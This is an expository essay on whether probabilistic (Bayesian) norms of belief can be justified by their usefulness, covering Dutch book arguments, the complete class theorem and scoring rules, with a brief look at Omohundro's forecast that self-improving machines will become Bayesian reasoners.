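# Deriving probabilistic epistemology from usefulness, and whether Bayesian reasoning attracts self-improving agents

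## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies which degrees of belief fit together and how they should change with evidence. Its central rules come from probability theory. Philosophers have defended those rules in several ways, and one recurring kind of argument is that an agent with almost any goals will tend to do worse at achieving them if its beliefs break the rules. Statisticians and economists have built their own versions of this argument. Since the 2000s, some artificial intelligence researchers have also predicted that machines able to redesign themselves will end up reasoning in the Bayesian way because they benefit from it.

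### An umbrella and a dark sky

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility" introduces the theory with a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella when she goes out. Carrying it is a nuisance whether or not it rains, but getting soaked is worse. The best outcome is to stay dry without carrying it. This example can illustrate most of the terms needed here.

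A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that before she looks out of the window her credence in rain today is 0.2. That number belongs to her prior, the credences she has before the evidence in question arrives. Her credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Write Cr(A) for her credence in A, and Ω for the proposition that covers every possibility. The axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives them, are then:

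- Cr(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A
- Cr(Ω) = 1
- Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true

Either it will rain or it won't, so if her credence in rain is 0.2, the last two axioms require her credence in a dry day to be 0.8. If it were 0.9 instead, her credences would add up to 1.1 and be incoherent, even though each number looks reasonable by itself.

Now she looks out and sees dark clouds. Conditionalization is the rule that she should replace her credence in a hypothesis H by her earlier credence in H given the evidence E, once E is all she has learned:

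Cr_new(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not 0

Bayes' theorem rewrites the right-hand side in terms that people usually find easier to estimate:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

Suppose she thinks dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. In a hundred mornings, she expects 20 rainy ones, 16 of them with dark clouds, and 80 dry ones, also 16 of them with dark clouds. Rain therefore follows on 16 of the 32 mornings with dark clouds, so her new credence in rain is 0.5. The formula gives the same result: (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5. Once she sees dark clouds, the possibilities without them drop to zero, and the other two grow by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Rain with clouds and dry with clouds each go from 0.16 to 0.5, so their ratio is unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this preservation of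 ratios is the essence of the rule.

Her credence still has to meet her wants. Let utilities measure how much she values each outcome:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 (dry, encumbered) | 7 (dry, encumbered) |
| Leave it | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry, free) |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o and P_A(o) is the probability of o if she does A. Taking the umbrella is worth 7 whether or not it rains. Leaving it was worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 before she looked, and is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 now. She should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 0.3, so seeing the clouds changes what she should do as well as what she should think.

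A Bayesian agent has coherent credences, updates them by conditionalization and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An argument can establish one of these properties without establishing the others.

None of them settles where the 0.2 came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of observers who see a hundred ravens in a day, all black. Depending on which coherent prior they started with, their confidence that the next raven will be black should rise, stay the same or fall. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add a norm, roughly that credences should be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. An argument from usefulness that established only coherence and conditionalization would therefore let an agent start with almost any coherent prior.

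"Useful" can also mean either useful by the agent's own credences or useful in fact. Suppose that where this woman lives, it rains after only one dark morning in ten. Carrying the umbrella on those mornings still brings her 7, but leaving it at home would bring 9 on average. Her reasoning is flawless by Bayesian standards, yet on dark mornings she does worse than a neighbour who leaves the umbrella at home without checking the sky. Expected utility is an average weighted by the agent's own credences, so a policy (a rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible observation) can be best by those credences and poor in fact. An argument that Bayesian reasoning is useful has to make clear which sense it means.

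### Good beliefs and good choices

Epistemic rationality concerns how well someone's beliefs fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality concerns how well someone's choices serve their ends. LessWrong's reference page *Bayesianism* assigns probability theory to the first and decision theory to the second. In the umbrella case the two work together, since the better-informed credence leads to the better choice. They can also conflict. If the woman is walking to a job interview and will come across better if she feels sure of sunshine, then certainty might serve her ends, assuming she could make herself certain, even though her evidence still supports a credence of 0.5.

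Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that norms of belief have authority because following them serves some end. Instrumentalists differ over which ends count. Lockard, in *Epistemic instrumentalism*, identifies "intellectualist" forms of the view, which count only epistemic ends, such as believing what is true. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, includes practical goals of many kinds. Accurate beliefs help people to find the right computer key, choose a meal and judge whether flattering the boss will pay off. Even a trivial fact, such as the state beverage of Delaware, might one day help someone win a quiz show. People who flout their evidence also lose the trust of others, and they may be out of practice at following it when the stakes are high. Willoughby compares this to health, which serves so many goals that nearly everyone has reason to look after it. The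 main objection to instrumentalism is that people seem bound by their evidence even when none of their goals is at stake.

Instrumentalism alone does not establish probabilistic norms. Willoughby is deliberately neutral about which epistemic norms are correct. The candidates include proportioning belief to evidence, relying on reliable processes and believing only what one knows. An argument for the Bayesian norms in particular must show that breaking the probability axioms, or updating in a non-Bayesian way, has a disadvantage that a looser habit of respecting evidence would not avoid.

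A single decision is not enough to show this. With the utilities above, the woman takes her umbrella whenever her credence in rain is over 0.3, so 0.5 is no more useful to her than 0.45 or 0.9. She would still take it if her credences were incoherent, with 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in a dry day, because the weighted utility of taking it is 0.5 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.7 and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 10 = 6. For exact credences to matter, the arguments need many decisions or an opponent who chooses the bets.

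### Justifying, explaining and predicting

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, tied credences to bets and argued that incoherent credences expose a person to a combination of bets that loses money however things turn out. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald treated statistical procedures as decisions. An option is dominated when another is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, the procedures that are not dominated are ones a Bayesian would use, or limits of such procedures. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), started from preferences among acts and derived both probabilities and utilities from them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this work to machines in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007).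 He argued that a system able to improve itself will remove its own harmful irrationalities, and that this "causes all systems to converge onto this small class of rational economic systems".

At least three claims go under the one name, and these people were not all making the same one. Ramsey even changed his reading of his own theory. He first treated subjective probability as a matter of psychology, but in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he recast it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

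One claim is that usefulness justifies probabilistic norms. This justifying claim is about what agents ought to do, so no survey of how people actually reason could refute it. It needs a proof that breaking the norm leads to some bad result, and a premise that such a result is a reason to believe differently. The proofs are mostly correct, and critics tend to attack the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard worry about betting arguments, which is that a guaranteed loss seems to give only a practical reason to follow a norm that was meant to be epistemic.

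Another claim is that usefulness explains why reasoners follow the norms. This needs empirical evidence, starting with evidence that they do follow them. *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, an introduction to Bayesian cognitive science, notes that the theory began as an account of how people should operate. Cognitive scientists now also use it to describe how minds do operate, with impressive models of perception, motor control and navigation. But the article on rivals to expected utility theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that typical individuals do not conform to that theory. These findings can both be true, since catching a ball and choosing between gambles may use quite different mental machinery, but they mean that conformity to the norms is uneven. Even a good fit between model and behaviour would not be enough. The explanatory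 claim also needs a causal history in which learning or natural selection favoured reasoners who came closer to the norms because doing so was useful. Supporting evidence would include, for instance, a better fit in tasks where mistakes have long had serious consequences.

The last claim is that usefulness predicts what self-improving agents will become. A theorem about ideal agents does not establish this, because self-improving agents do not start out ideal. Human behavior is also a doubtful guide, since Omohundro holds that the rational agent of economics is a poor model of people but will be a much better model of AI systems. Supporting the claim requires a step-by-step account of how agents that are not yet Bayesian change, and eventually observations of systems that have had the chance to alter themselves.

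Establishing one of these claims gives little support to the others. The norms could be fully justified even if no reasoner followed them. Machines could converge on Bayesian methods merely because their engineers learned those methods at university. The prediction would then be correct, but the explanation that machines adopt the methods because they are useful to them would be false. Even if every advanced machine did come to reason this way because it was useful, a sceptic about epistemic instrumentalism could still question whether that bears on how anyone ought to believe.

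### Staying put and being drawn in

People often state the predictive claim by calling Bayesian reasoning an attractor, meaning a state that a process moves towards from a range of starting points. For example, the bottom of a round-bottomed bowl is an attractor for a marble. A marble released anywhere on the side rolls down, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. If it is then nudged, it rolls back.

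On a level table, the marble stays wherever someone leaves it, so every point is a resting place, but no point draws the marble in from anywhere else. We therefore can't infer from a marble staying at rest where other marbles will go. Conversely, a marble in a frictionless bowl is pushed towards the bottom from either side but never settles there, because it overshoots each time.

The prediction that Bayesian reasoning attracts self-improving agents requires both that Bayesian agents stay Bayesian and that at least some other agents become Bayesian. A way of reasoning is reflectively stable if an agent using it would keep it, given the chance to redesign itself or choose its successor. If Bayesian reasoning is stable in this sense, a machine that is already Bayesian will remain so, but a non-Bayesian machine may not become Bayesian. A machine with a fixed rule against altering itself would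 also keep its way of reasoning, Bayesian or not, so stability alone doesn't show that a way of reasoning attracts other agents.

A non-Bayesian agent is pushed toward Bayesian reasoning only if it judges a step in that direction to be worth taking, and it must make that judgement with its current credences and preferences, faults included. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, notes that although the expected utility theorem shows that an agent whose decisions do not fit the theory is open to exploitation, this does not directly imply that the agent will be driven to change. It also notes that real agents can only be approximately rational. The push might therefore fade before an agent becomes fully Bayesian, because the agent has no reason to go further once removing its remaining errors would take more computation than the improvement is worth. Different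 agents could then stop at different points, as marbles come to rest all over the floor of a wide, flat-bottomed bowl.

The size of the basin of attraction, the range of starting points from which agents move towards Bayesian reasoning, also matters. A small dimple in a tabletop attracts only marbles already at its edge. Similarly, if the only agents that move towards Bayesian reasoning were already nearly Bayesian, the prediction is true of them but is of little use for other agents. In Omohundro's version, the starting point makes no difference, so the basin must be very large.

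## Avoiding guaranteed losses: the betting argument and the complete class theorem

A policy can be best by an agent's own credences and still turn out badly, as it did for the woman who carries an umbrella on dark mornings that mostly stay dry. But a loss in every possible state of the world is a loss whatever the agent believes. If incoherent credences led to such losses and coherent ones did not, agents with almost any goals would have a reason to be coherent.

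### Two tickets for $1.20

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain today and also a credence of 0.6 that it will not. She therefore regards $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and the same price as fair for a ticket that pays $1 only if it does not rain. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

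If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $0.80, and she would have had to pay out $1. Her loss per dollar of stake is the difference between 1 and the sum of her two credences, so the bookmaker can increase her total loss by raising the stakes. With credences of 0.51 and 0.51, she would lose $20 on a pair of $1,000 tickets.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book: each bet is at a price the agent regards as fair, yet together they guarantee her a net loss. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, a survey of the subject, starts from the assumption that an agent with credence p in a proposition will buy or sell, for p × S, a ticket that pays S if the proposition is true. The Dutch book theorem is that whenever such prices break the axioms of probability, there is a Dutch book made up of bets at those prices. The proof has a recipe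 for each axiom:

- *Credences must not be negative.* If her credence in something were −0.1, she would pay someone $0.10 to accept a ticket that she might then have to honour for $1.
- *A certainty must have credence 1.* If her credence that it will either rain or not is 0.95, she sells a ticket on it for $0.95 and has to pay out $1. If it is 1.05, she buys the ticket for $1.05 and gets $1 back.
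- *Credences in incompatible propositions must add up.* Say her credence is 0.3 that a horse called Ash will win a race, 0.2 that Birch will, and 0.6 that one or the other will. She sells the tickets on the separate horses for $0.50 in all and buys the ticket on the pair for $0.60. Whatever she collects on the pair she pays out on the winner, so she is $0.10 down whichever horse wins. If her credence in the pair were below 0.5, the bookmaker would swap the buying and the selling.

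Deriving a norm from the theorem takes a few more steps. An agent's credences match her betting prices. If those prices break the axioms, a Dutch book exists, so a bookmaker can make bets with her that together guarantee her a loss. Anyone open to such losses is irrational, so incoherent credences are irrational.

The theorem alone doesn't show that coherent agents are safe from guaranteed losses. If they aren't, nobody would gain by becoming coherent. Hájek compares the argument on its own to warning people that if they break some rule they will eventually die, which is also true of everyone who keeps it. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955, showing that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no Dutch book exists at those prices. A bet at a fair price has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own credences. When those credences are coherent, the expected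 gain of a set of bets is the sum of the separate expected gains, so it is also zero. The set therefore can't guarantee a loss, because its expected gain would then be negative.

The converse needs qualification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Kemeny and Lehman restricted it to finite sets of bets. The axioms must also require certainty about more than the truths of elementary logic. Otherwise a coherent agent could guarantee herself a loss by betting against the proposition that nothing is both red and green all over. A coherent agent who updates badly may still lose through bets spread over time.

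### Prices, packages and bookmakers

Critics usually dispute the premises rather than the theorems, starting with the claim that credences fix betting prices. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble at odds far from her credences. Someone who can't stand the anxiety of betting may refuse a ticket that she is nearly sure would win. A harder case in the Stanford Encyclopedia involves a person who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems sensible, but $0.50 is not the price that best protects her money. Because the statement is true or false as a matter of logic, that price exposes her to a sure loss, while a price of $0 or $1 gives her a chance of avoiding one.

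The bets could be in utility instead of money, which would solve the bus fare problem. But decision theorists usually get utilities from theorems like Savage's, which also yield probabilities. Hájek points out that this may make the bets redundant, since such a theorem is already an argument for coherence.

The philosopher Brian Hedden noticed that the standard way of judging a bet fair assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove, namely that the credence against a proposition is 1 minus the credence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports this problem. Buying the rain ticket for $0.60 gains the agent $0.40 if it rains and loses her $0.60 if it doesn't. Weighted by her credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the purchase is worth 0.24 − 0.36 = −$0.12, so she should turn it down. Her break-even price is $0.50, and at that price the two tickets cost $1 together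 and the bookmaker makes nothing. An incoherent agent who weighs both outcomes by her own credences therefore avoids the most famous Dutch book.

The argument also assumes that bets that are fair individually are also fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. She might risk $2 on either of two bets but not on both, because losing both would leave her without her bus fare. Hájek gives an example that doesn't depend on being short of money. He is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood. This objection affects only the argument for additivity, because the recipes for negative credences and for certainties use one bet at a time.

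The problem is worse with infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, whom Hájek discusses, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and will have Eve expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many of them. She is better off eating each piece, whatever she does with the others, but eating them all is a disaster.

The betting argument also assumes that a bookmaker threatens to exploit incoherent credences. Hájek compares this threat with the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which one can avoid by never going there. That possibility is no reason to stay away unless it is likely enough to matter. Most people don't meet traders who know their credences and want to exploit them, and those who do can refuse to bet. The threat is real, and an agent should post coherent prices, if an opponent who wants her money can choose the stakes and direction of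 every bet and she can't refuse, but few decisions resemble that.

Hájek also pointed out that incoherent credences can lead to a sure gain. The woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 thinks $0.60 is a fair price for selling tickets as well as for buying them. If a careless or generous trader buys both from her, she collects $1.20, pays out $1 and is $0.20 better off whatever the weather. Hájek calls this a Czech book. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to avoid incoherence, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally strong reason to favor it.

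He replies by letting agents accept bets that look favourable to them, as well as bets that look exactly fair. A coherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both tickets if they are offered at $0.40 each, and she too makes a sure $0.20. So any agent can make a guaranteed gain, but only an incoherent agent can suffer a guaranteed loss from bets that look fair or favourable to her. This restores a difference between the two kinds of agent. But it doesn't make the loss more likely than the gain, and whether the incoherent woman ends up richer or poorer still depends on who trades with her.

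### When the loss is only a symptom

Many defenders of the argument reply that it doesn't depend on anyone losing money. Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor only in passing. He thought it absurd that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how her options were presented. Brian Skyrms developed this into a reading on which the Dutch book merely dramatises an inconsistency. Anyone who holds both weather tickets is certain to receive $1. The woman values that dollar at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes as a banknote. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". On this reading, it doesn't matter whether bookmakers exist or whether she would refuse to deal with them. The Czech book exposes the same double valuation, so it isn't a counterargument either.

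This reading has the same problem with packages, though. Someone who denies that two bets must be worth the same together as they are separately won't agree that she has given the same thing two different values. And some incoherent agents give only one valuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard of the proof. She breaks the axioms if they require certainty about necessary truths, but it is hard to find two conflicting valuations that she holds.

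David Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, tried to take preferences out of the argument. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality, and Christensen thinks that someone more confident of P than of "P or Q" falls short in much the same way. The fault doesn't seem to lie in her preferences. He had earlier imagined a police force that tortures people who break the laws of probability. It would give everyone a reason to be coherent, but not the kind of reason Bayesians are after. He therefore proposed that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair whether or not the agent would ever take them. In a later version he began with "simple agents", who care only about money and value each extra dollar equally. If a simple agent's credences sanction bets that are certain to lose, he argued, those credences are defective, and they would be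 defective in anyone else too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the fault lies in the combination of the simple agent's credences and preferences, so we can't assume that the same credences would be faulty in a different agent. A simple agent would even benefit from staying incoherent if the traders around her always offered her the winning side of a bet.

On Christensen's reading, the betting argument is no longer an argument from usefulness, and he didn't mean it to be, since he treats coherence as something like logical consistency. On Skyrms's reading, it is at most partly one. Credences matter there because they guide action, and an agent whose choices change with the wording of her options may serve her own ends badly. How badly depends on how often the different wordings come up and how much each lapse sets her back, which no theorem about possible bets can establish. This matters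 most for the prediction about self-improving machines, because a machine that rewrites itself to better achieve its goals has no reason to repair an inconsistency that doesn't hinder them.

### Comparing policies state by state

In *Complete Class*, a LessWrong post, Abram Demski (2018) agrees that a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency in belief, and considers this a serious flaw in the Dutch book argument because he wants an argument that starts from consequences. He finds one in the complete class theorems, which include Wald's theorem about statistical decisions.

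The ingredients are states of the world, observations, actions and losses. A policy δ picks an action after each observation x. The loss L(θ, a) measures how bad action a is in state θ, and P(x | θ) is the chance of observing x in that state. The risk of a policy in a state is its average loss there:

R(θ, δ) = Σ P(x | θ) × L(θ, δ(x)), where the sum runs over the observations x

The umbrella example fits this mould. The states are rain and a dry day, and the sky is dark on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. Let the loss be 10 minus the utility. Taking the umbrella then costs 3 in any weather, and leaving it costs 10 in the rain and nothing on a dry day. There are four policies:

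| Policy | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 3 | 3 |
| Never take it | 10 | 0 |
| Take it if the sky is dark | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Take it if the sky is clear | 8.6 | 2.4 |

The 4.4, for instance, is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10, because on a fifth of rainy mornings the sky is clear and she gets soaked. Taking the umbrella only under a clear sky is dominated, since taking it only under a dark sky has a lower risk in both states. The other three policies are admissible, meaning that no available policy dominates them. The comparison uses her utilities and the chances of a dark sky, but not her credence in rain.

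Agents may also leave a choice to chance. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of statistics lecture notes, builds this in by defining a policy as the probability of each action after each observation. An example of Demski's shows why it matters. There are two states, A and B, and nothing to observe. This time the numbers are payoffs, so higher is better:

| Option | Payoff in A | Payoff in B |
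|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 2 | 2 |
| A-option | 10 | 1 |
| B-option | 1 | 10 |
| Fair coin between the A-option and the B-option | 5.5 | 5.5 |

No Bayesian agent would choose the safe option, even though neither the A-option nor the B-option dominates it. With credence p in state A, the A-option is worth 1 + 9p and the B-option is worth 10 − 9p, so the better of them is always worth at least 5.5, while the safe option is worth only 2. Without the coin, the safe option would be admissible but not best under any prior. Using the coin to choose between the A-option and the B-option pays 5.5 on average in either state, so the safe option is no longer admissible.

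### From admissible policies to priors

To state the theorem, take an agent's prior and average a policy's risk over the states, weighted by that prior. A policy is Bayes-optimal for the prior if no other policy has a lower average. Suppose that the states, observations and actions are all finite in number and that agents may mix policies. Then:

- If a policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state positive weight, it is admissible.
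- If a policy is admissible, it is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and at least one such prior gives every state positive weight.

Shaw (2019) proves a version of the first part by contradiction in the lecture slides *Statistical Inference*. If another policy dominated a Bayes-optimal one, it would also have a lower average risk, which is impossible. The proof depends on the positive weights. For someone certain that it will stay dry, leaving her umbrella at home is Bayes-optimal whether or not she also leaves the bedroom window open. But leaving the window open is dominated, because it is no better if it stays dry and worse if it rains.

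The second part is more surprising because it derives a prior from a policy that may have been chosen without one. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its risk in rain on one axis and its risk on a dry day on the other. By mixing two policies, an agent can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. The points that would improve on an admissible policy have lower risk in at least one state and higher risk in neither. None of these points is achievable, and they also form a convex region. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap (or a plane or hyperplane, if there are more than two states). The direction perpendicular to this line gives a weight for each state. Neither weight can be negative, or the line would cut into the region of improvements. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior, and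 since every achievable point lies on the line or beyond it, no policy has a lower average risk under that prior than the admissible one.

For the policy of taking the umbrella under dark skies, one such line is

0.2 × (risk in rain) + 0.8 × (risk on a dry day) = 1.36

Its weights come from the original example's prior probability of 0.2 for rain. With these weights, never taking the umbrella scores 2, always taking it scores 3, and taking it under clear skies scores 3.64.

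The line guarantees only that no weight is negative, and a zero weight would break the match between the two parts of the theorem. In the comments on Demski's post, the user jessicata gave a case where a zero is unavoidable. An agent announces a probability p that a coin will land heads and suffers a loss of (1 − p)² if it lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Announcing 0 is admissible, because nothing else does as well when the coin lands tails. But an agent minimizes its expected loss by announcing its credence in heads, so only an agent with zero credence in heads would announce 0. Demski accepted the correction and suspected, correctly, that the problem disappears when there are finitely many actions. The achievable points then form a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the line at an admissible point can always be tilted until every weight is positive. In jessicata's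 case the possible announcements trace a curve, and the only suitable line at p = 0 gives heads a weight of zero.

### Does it do better than hypothetical bets?

Demski regards the complete class theorem as a more purely consequentialist foundation because it concerns the decision the agent actually faces. It compares the policies available to her in the states she thinks possible. A Dutch book argument constrains her real choices by what would happen in an imaginary series of bets, and he sees no consequentialist reason to accept such a constraint. He also likes that the theorem exposes an irrational choice by helping the agent, whereas a bookmaker would exploit her. Someone can show an agent who is about to take the safe option that a coin toss is better in both states, without the two of them first agreeing on how likely the states are. That makes the argument a better candidate for explaining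 why agents might change, as well as why they should.

However, an argument for probabilities should not assume them, and the theorem as stated does so in two places. It takes as given the probability of each observation in each state, and it requires coins with known odds.

Demski removes the chances of observations by describing the states more finely. Instead of one state in which the temperature is zero and the thermometer sometimes reads one degree, there is a state where it reads zero and another where it reads one. Each state then fixes what the agent will observe. This is mathematically valid, but the umbrella example shows a drawback. The finer states are rain with a dark sky, rain with a clear sky, and the same two for a dry day. Taking the umbrella only under a clear sky is now admissible, because it beats its opposite whenever rain falls from a clear sky and whenever a dark morning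 stays dry. It is also Bayes-optimal under a prior in which clear skies predict rain. Every other policy in the example becomes admissible too, because the finer states remove the assumption about how often rainy mornings are dark, which had ruled out the perverse policy.

The coins are harder to do without. Demski first makes the outcome of the toss part of the state as well, but the coin then no longer dominates the safe option. If heads means the A-option, the coin gives 10 in state A with heads but only 1 in state A with tails, where the safe option gives 2. So the agent must already have some way of weighing heads against tails. Demski derives it from her preferences within each original state, using a theorem by Marcus Pivato about separable preferences. Roughly, preferences are separable if what happens when the coin lands heads doesn't affect how she ranks the outcomes when it lands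 tails. Demski presents this as a sketch. If it works, it replaces an assumption about probabilities with one about preferences, which is progress, but an agent whose preferences aren't separable has no obvious reason to accept the argument.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that nobody needs to maximise expected utility. Like Demski, he objects that standard arguments for expected utility test an agent's consistency across choices she will never face. He thinks advice should promote her welfare in the choice she does face. When the chances are unknown, he thinks the only such advice everyone should accept is not to choose a dominated action. When the chances are known, he adds that she shouldn't choose an action if another is at least as likely to reach every level of welfare and more likely to reach some. He considers any choice that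 meets these conditions rational. Maximising expected utility meets them, but so does maximising the median outcome, and he gives neither special status.

Demski reports that in the published version of the paper, *Actualist Rationality*, Manski dismisses the complete class theorem as one more bad argument. Demski thinks the theorem answers Manski's concerns almost precisely, because it relies on dominance in the actual choice. That holds only if averages over coin tosses count toward dominance.

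Half the time, the coin in Demski's example leaves the agent with a payoff of 1, while the safe option always pays at least 2. By Manski's tests, either choice is rational. If the payoffs are utilities in the usual technical sense, then the agent by definition prefers an even chance of 1 or 10 to a certain 2, but treating them as utilities assumes that she already maximises expected utility whenever the chances are known.

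One of Manski's examples isolates the disagreement. A farmer has three fields. He can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. Corn earns 2 per field in one state of the world and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and an empty field earns 0. Suppose he plants corn in the first field, soy in the second, and nothing in the third. He has chosen corn over soy, soy over nothing, and nothing over corn, which is a cycle. But the plan earns 1 in either state, and none of his other seven plans dominates it. Manski concludes that the plan is rational.

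Now suppose the farmer plants soy in the middle field and corn in the last, and tosses a coin to choose the crop for the field that can take either. He will earn 3 or 0, depending on the coin and the state, and his average is 1.5 in both states. By the complete class theorem's standard, this dominates his original plan. A cautious farmer could reasonably prefer the certain 1 to a gamble that might pay 0. But if he can plant half the field with each crop, he gets 1.5 for certain, and he should switch even under Manski's rule. So the case for mixing is strong when an agent can divide her options or will face many similar choices, but weak when she has a single indivisible choice.

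The theorem also requires numerical utilities and, in the form given here, finite sets. Demski notes that the justification for Bayesianism is weaker without finiteness. Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem allows almost any prior. In the original umbrella example, taking the umbrella only under dark skies is Bayes-optimal for any prior probability of rain from about 0.10 to 0.63. Above that range, the best policy is always to take the umbrella, and below it, the best policy is never to take it. All three policies are admissible, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one.

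It also gives no reason to think that the agent has a prior at all. Someone who takes an umbrella under dark skies only because her mother did will act exactly like a Bayesian with a prior in that range. In another comment on the post, jessicata objected that the theorem lets us rationalise an admissible choice as maximising a weighted sum, but doesn't show that anyone arrived at the choice that way. Demski largely agreed. The weights needn't stand for beliefs, either. Demski shows that if people take the place of states, the same proof yields a weight for each person's interests in a group decision.

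A Bayesian policy also doesn't necessarily improve on a non-Bayesian one. For each inadmissible policy, some admissible policy dominates it, but the agent has to find that policy. Suppose the true state is A. An agent who takes the safe option gets 2, but if she becomes a Bayesian with a high credence in B, she will take the B-option and get 1.

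## Accurate beliefs as useful beliefs when future decisions are unknown

The complete class theorem is about policies for a decision whose options and losses the agent already knows. But people form many of their beliefs before they know what decisions they will face. The woman with the umbrella may look at the sky over breakfast and only later find out whether she has to decide about a raincoat, a picnic or a bet with a colleague. Her decision about the umbrella depended only on whether her credence in rain was above 0.3, but finer differences between credences can matter when she might face other decisions.

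In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) assumes that all value is ultimately practical. He uses a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989 to work out how much a credence is worth to an agent who will base decisions on it but doesn't yet know which ones. He concludes that she should value it for its accuracy, meaning its closeness to the truth. The ideal is a credence of 1 in every true proposition and 0 in every false one.

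### Measuring distance from the truth

A scoring rule measures how inaccurate a credence is, given whether the proposition is true. A credence of x scores g₁(x) if the proposition is true and g₀(x) if it is false, and lower scores are better. Under any sensible rule, g₁ falls and g₀ rises as x increases.

Absolute error, the obvious candidate for measuring inaccuracy, can favour inconsistent beliefs. It gives a credence x a score of 1 − x if the proposition is true and x if it is false, so lower scores are better. Levinstein gives the example of drawing one ball at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour is off by 2/3 for the colour drawn and by 1/3 for each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A person with a credence of 0 in each colour is off by 1 for the colour drawn and by 0 for the others, for a total of 1. The second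 person therefore counts as more accurate whichever ball is drawn, even though she is certain of each colour that it won't be drawn. Adding up squared errors reverses the ranking, because the credences of 1/3 then score 2/3 and the zeros still score 1.

The problem also arises with a single proposition. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects an absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from her own credence, but only 0.3 from a credence of 1. If she wanted to minimize absolute error, she would want to become certain of rain without having learned anything. With squared error, she expects 0.21 from her own credence and 0.3 from certainty, and every other credence has a higher expected error than 0.7.

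A scoring rule is proper if every coherent credence expects itself to do at least as well as any other, and strictly proper if it expects itself to do better. For a credence p in one proposition, this means that

p × g₁(y) + (1 − p) × g₀(y)

is lowest when y = p. Squared error passes this test and absolute error fails it. But absolute error is also a measure of closeness to the truth, so it isn't obvious why accuracy should require a proper rule.

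### From decisions to scores

In the umbrella decision, the wrong choice loses her 7 if it rains (she gets 0 instead of 7) and 3 if it stays dry (she gets 7 instead of 10). Let W = 10 be the sum of these losses, and let t = 0.3 be the threshold credence in rain at which she switches options. The wrong choice then loses her (1 − t) × W in rain and t × W on a dry day. We can describe any choice between two options this way if one is better when the proposition is true and the other when it is false. The threshold t determines which option the agent chooses at each credence, and W measures the stakes.

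If the proposition is true, an agent with credence x wrongly holds back whenever t is at least x, and her loss is 1 − t per unit of stakes. If it is false, she wrongly goes ahead whenever t is below x, and her loss is t per unit of stakes.

Now suppose she doesn't know which threshold she will face. Let m(t) be the weight she gives to each threshold, which is how strongly she expects it multiplied by how much she expects to be at stake. Adding up the decisions she would get wrong gives her average loss:

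- If the proposition is true, g₁(x) = ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, for t from x to 1
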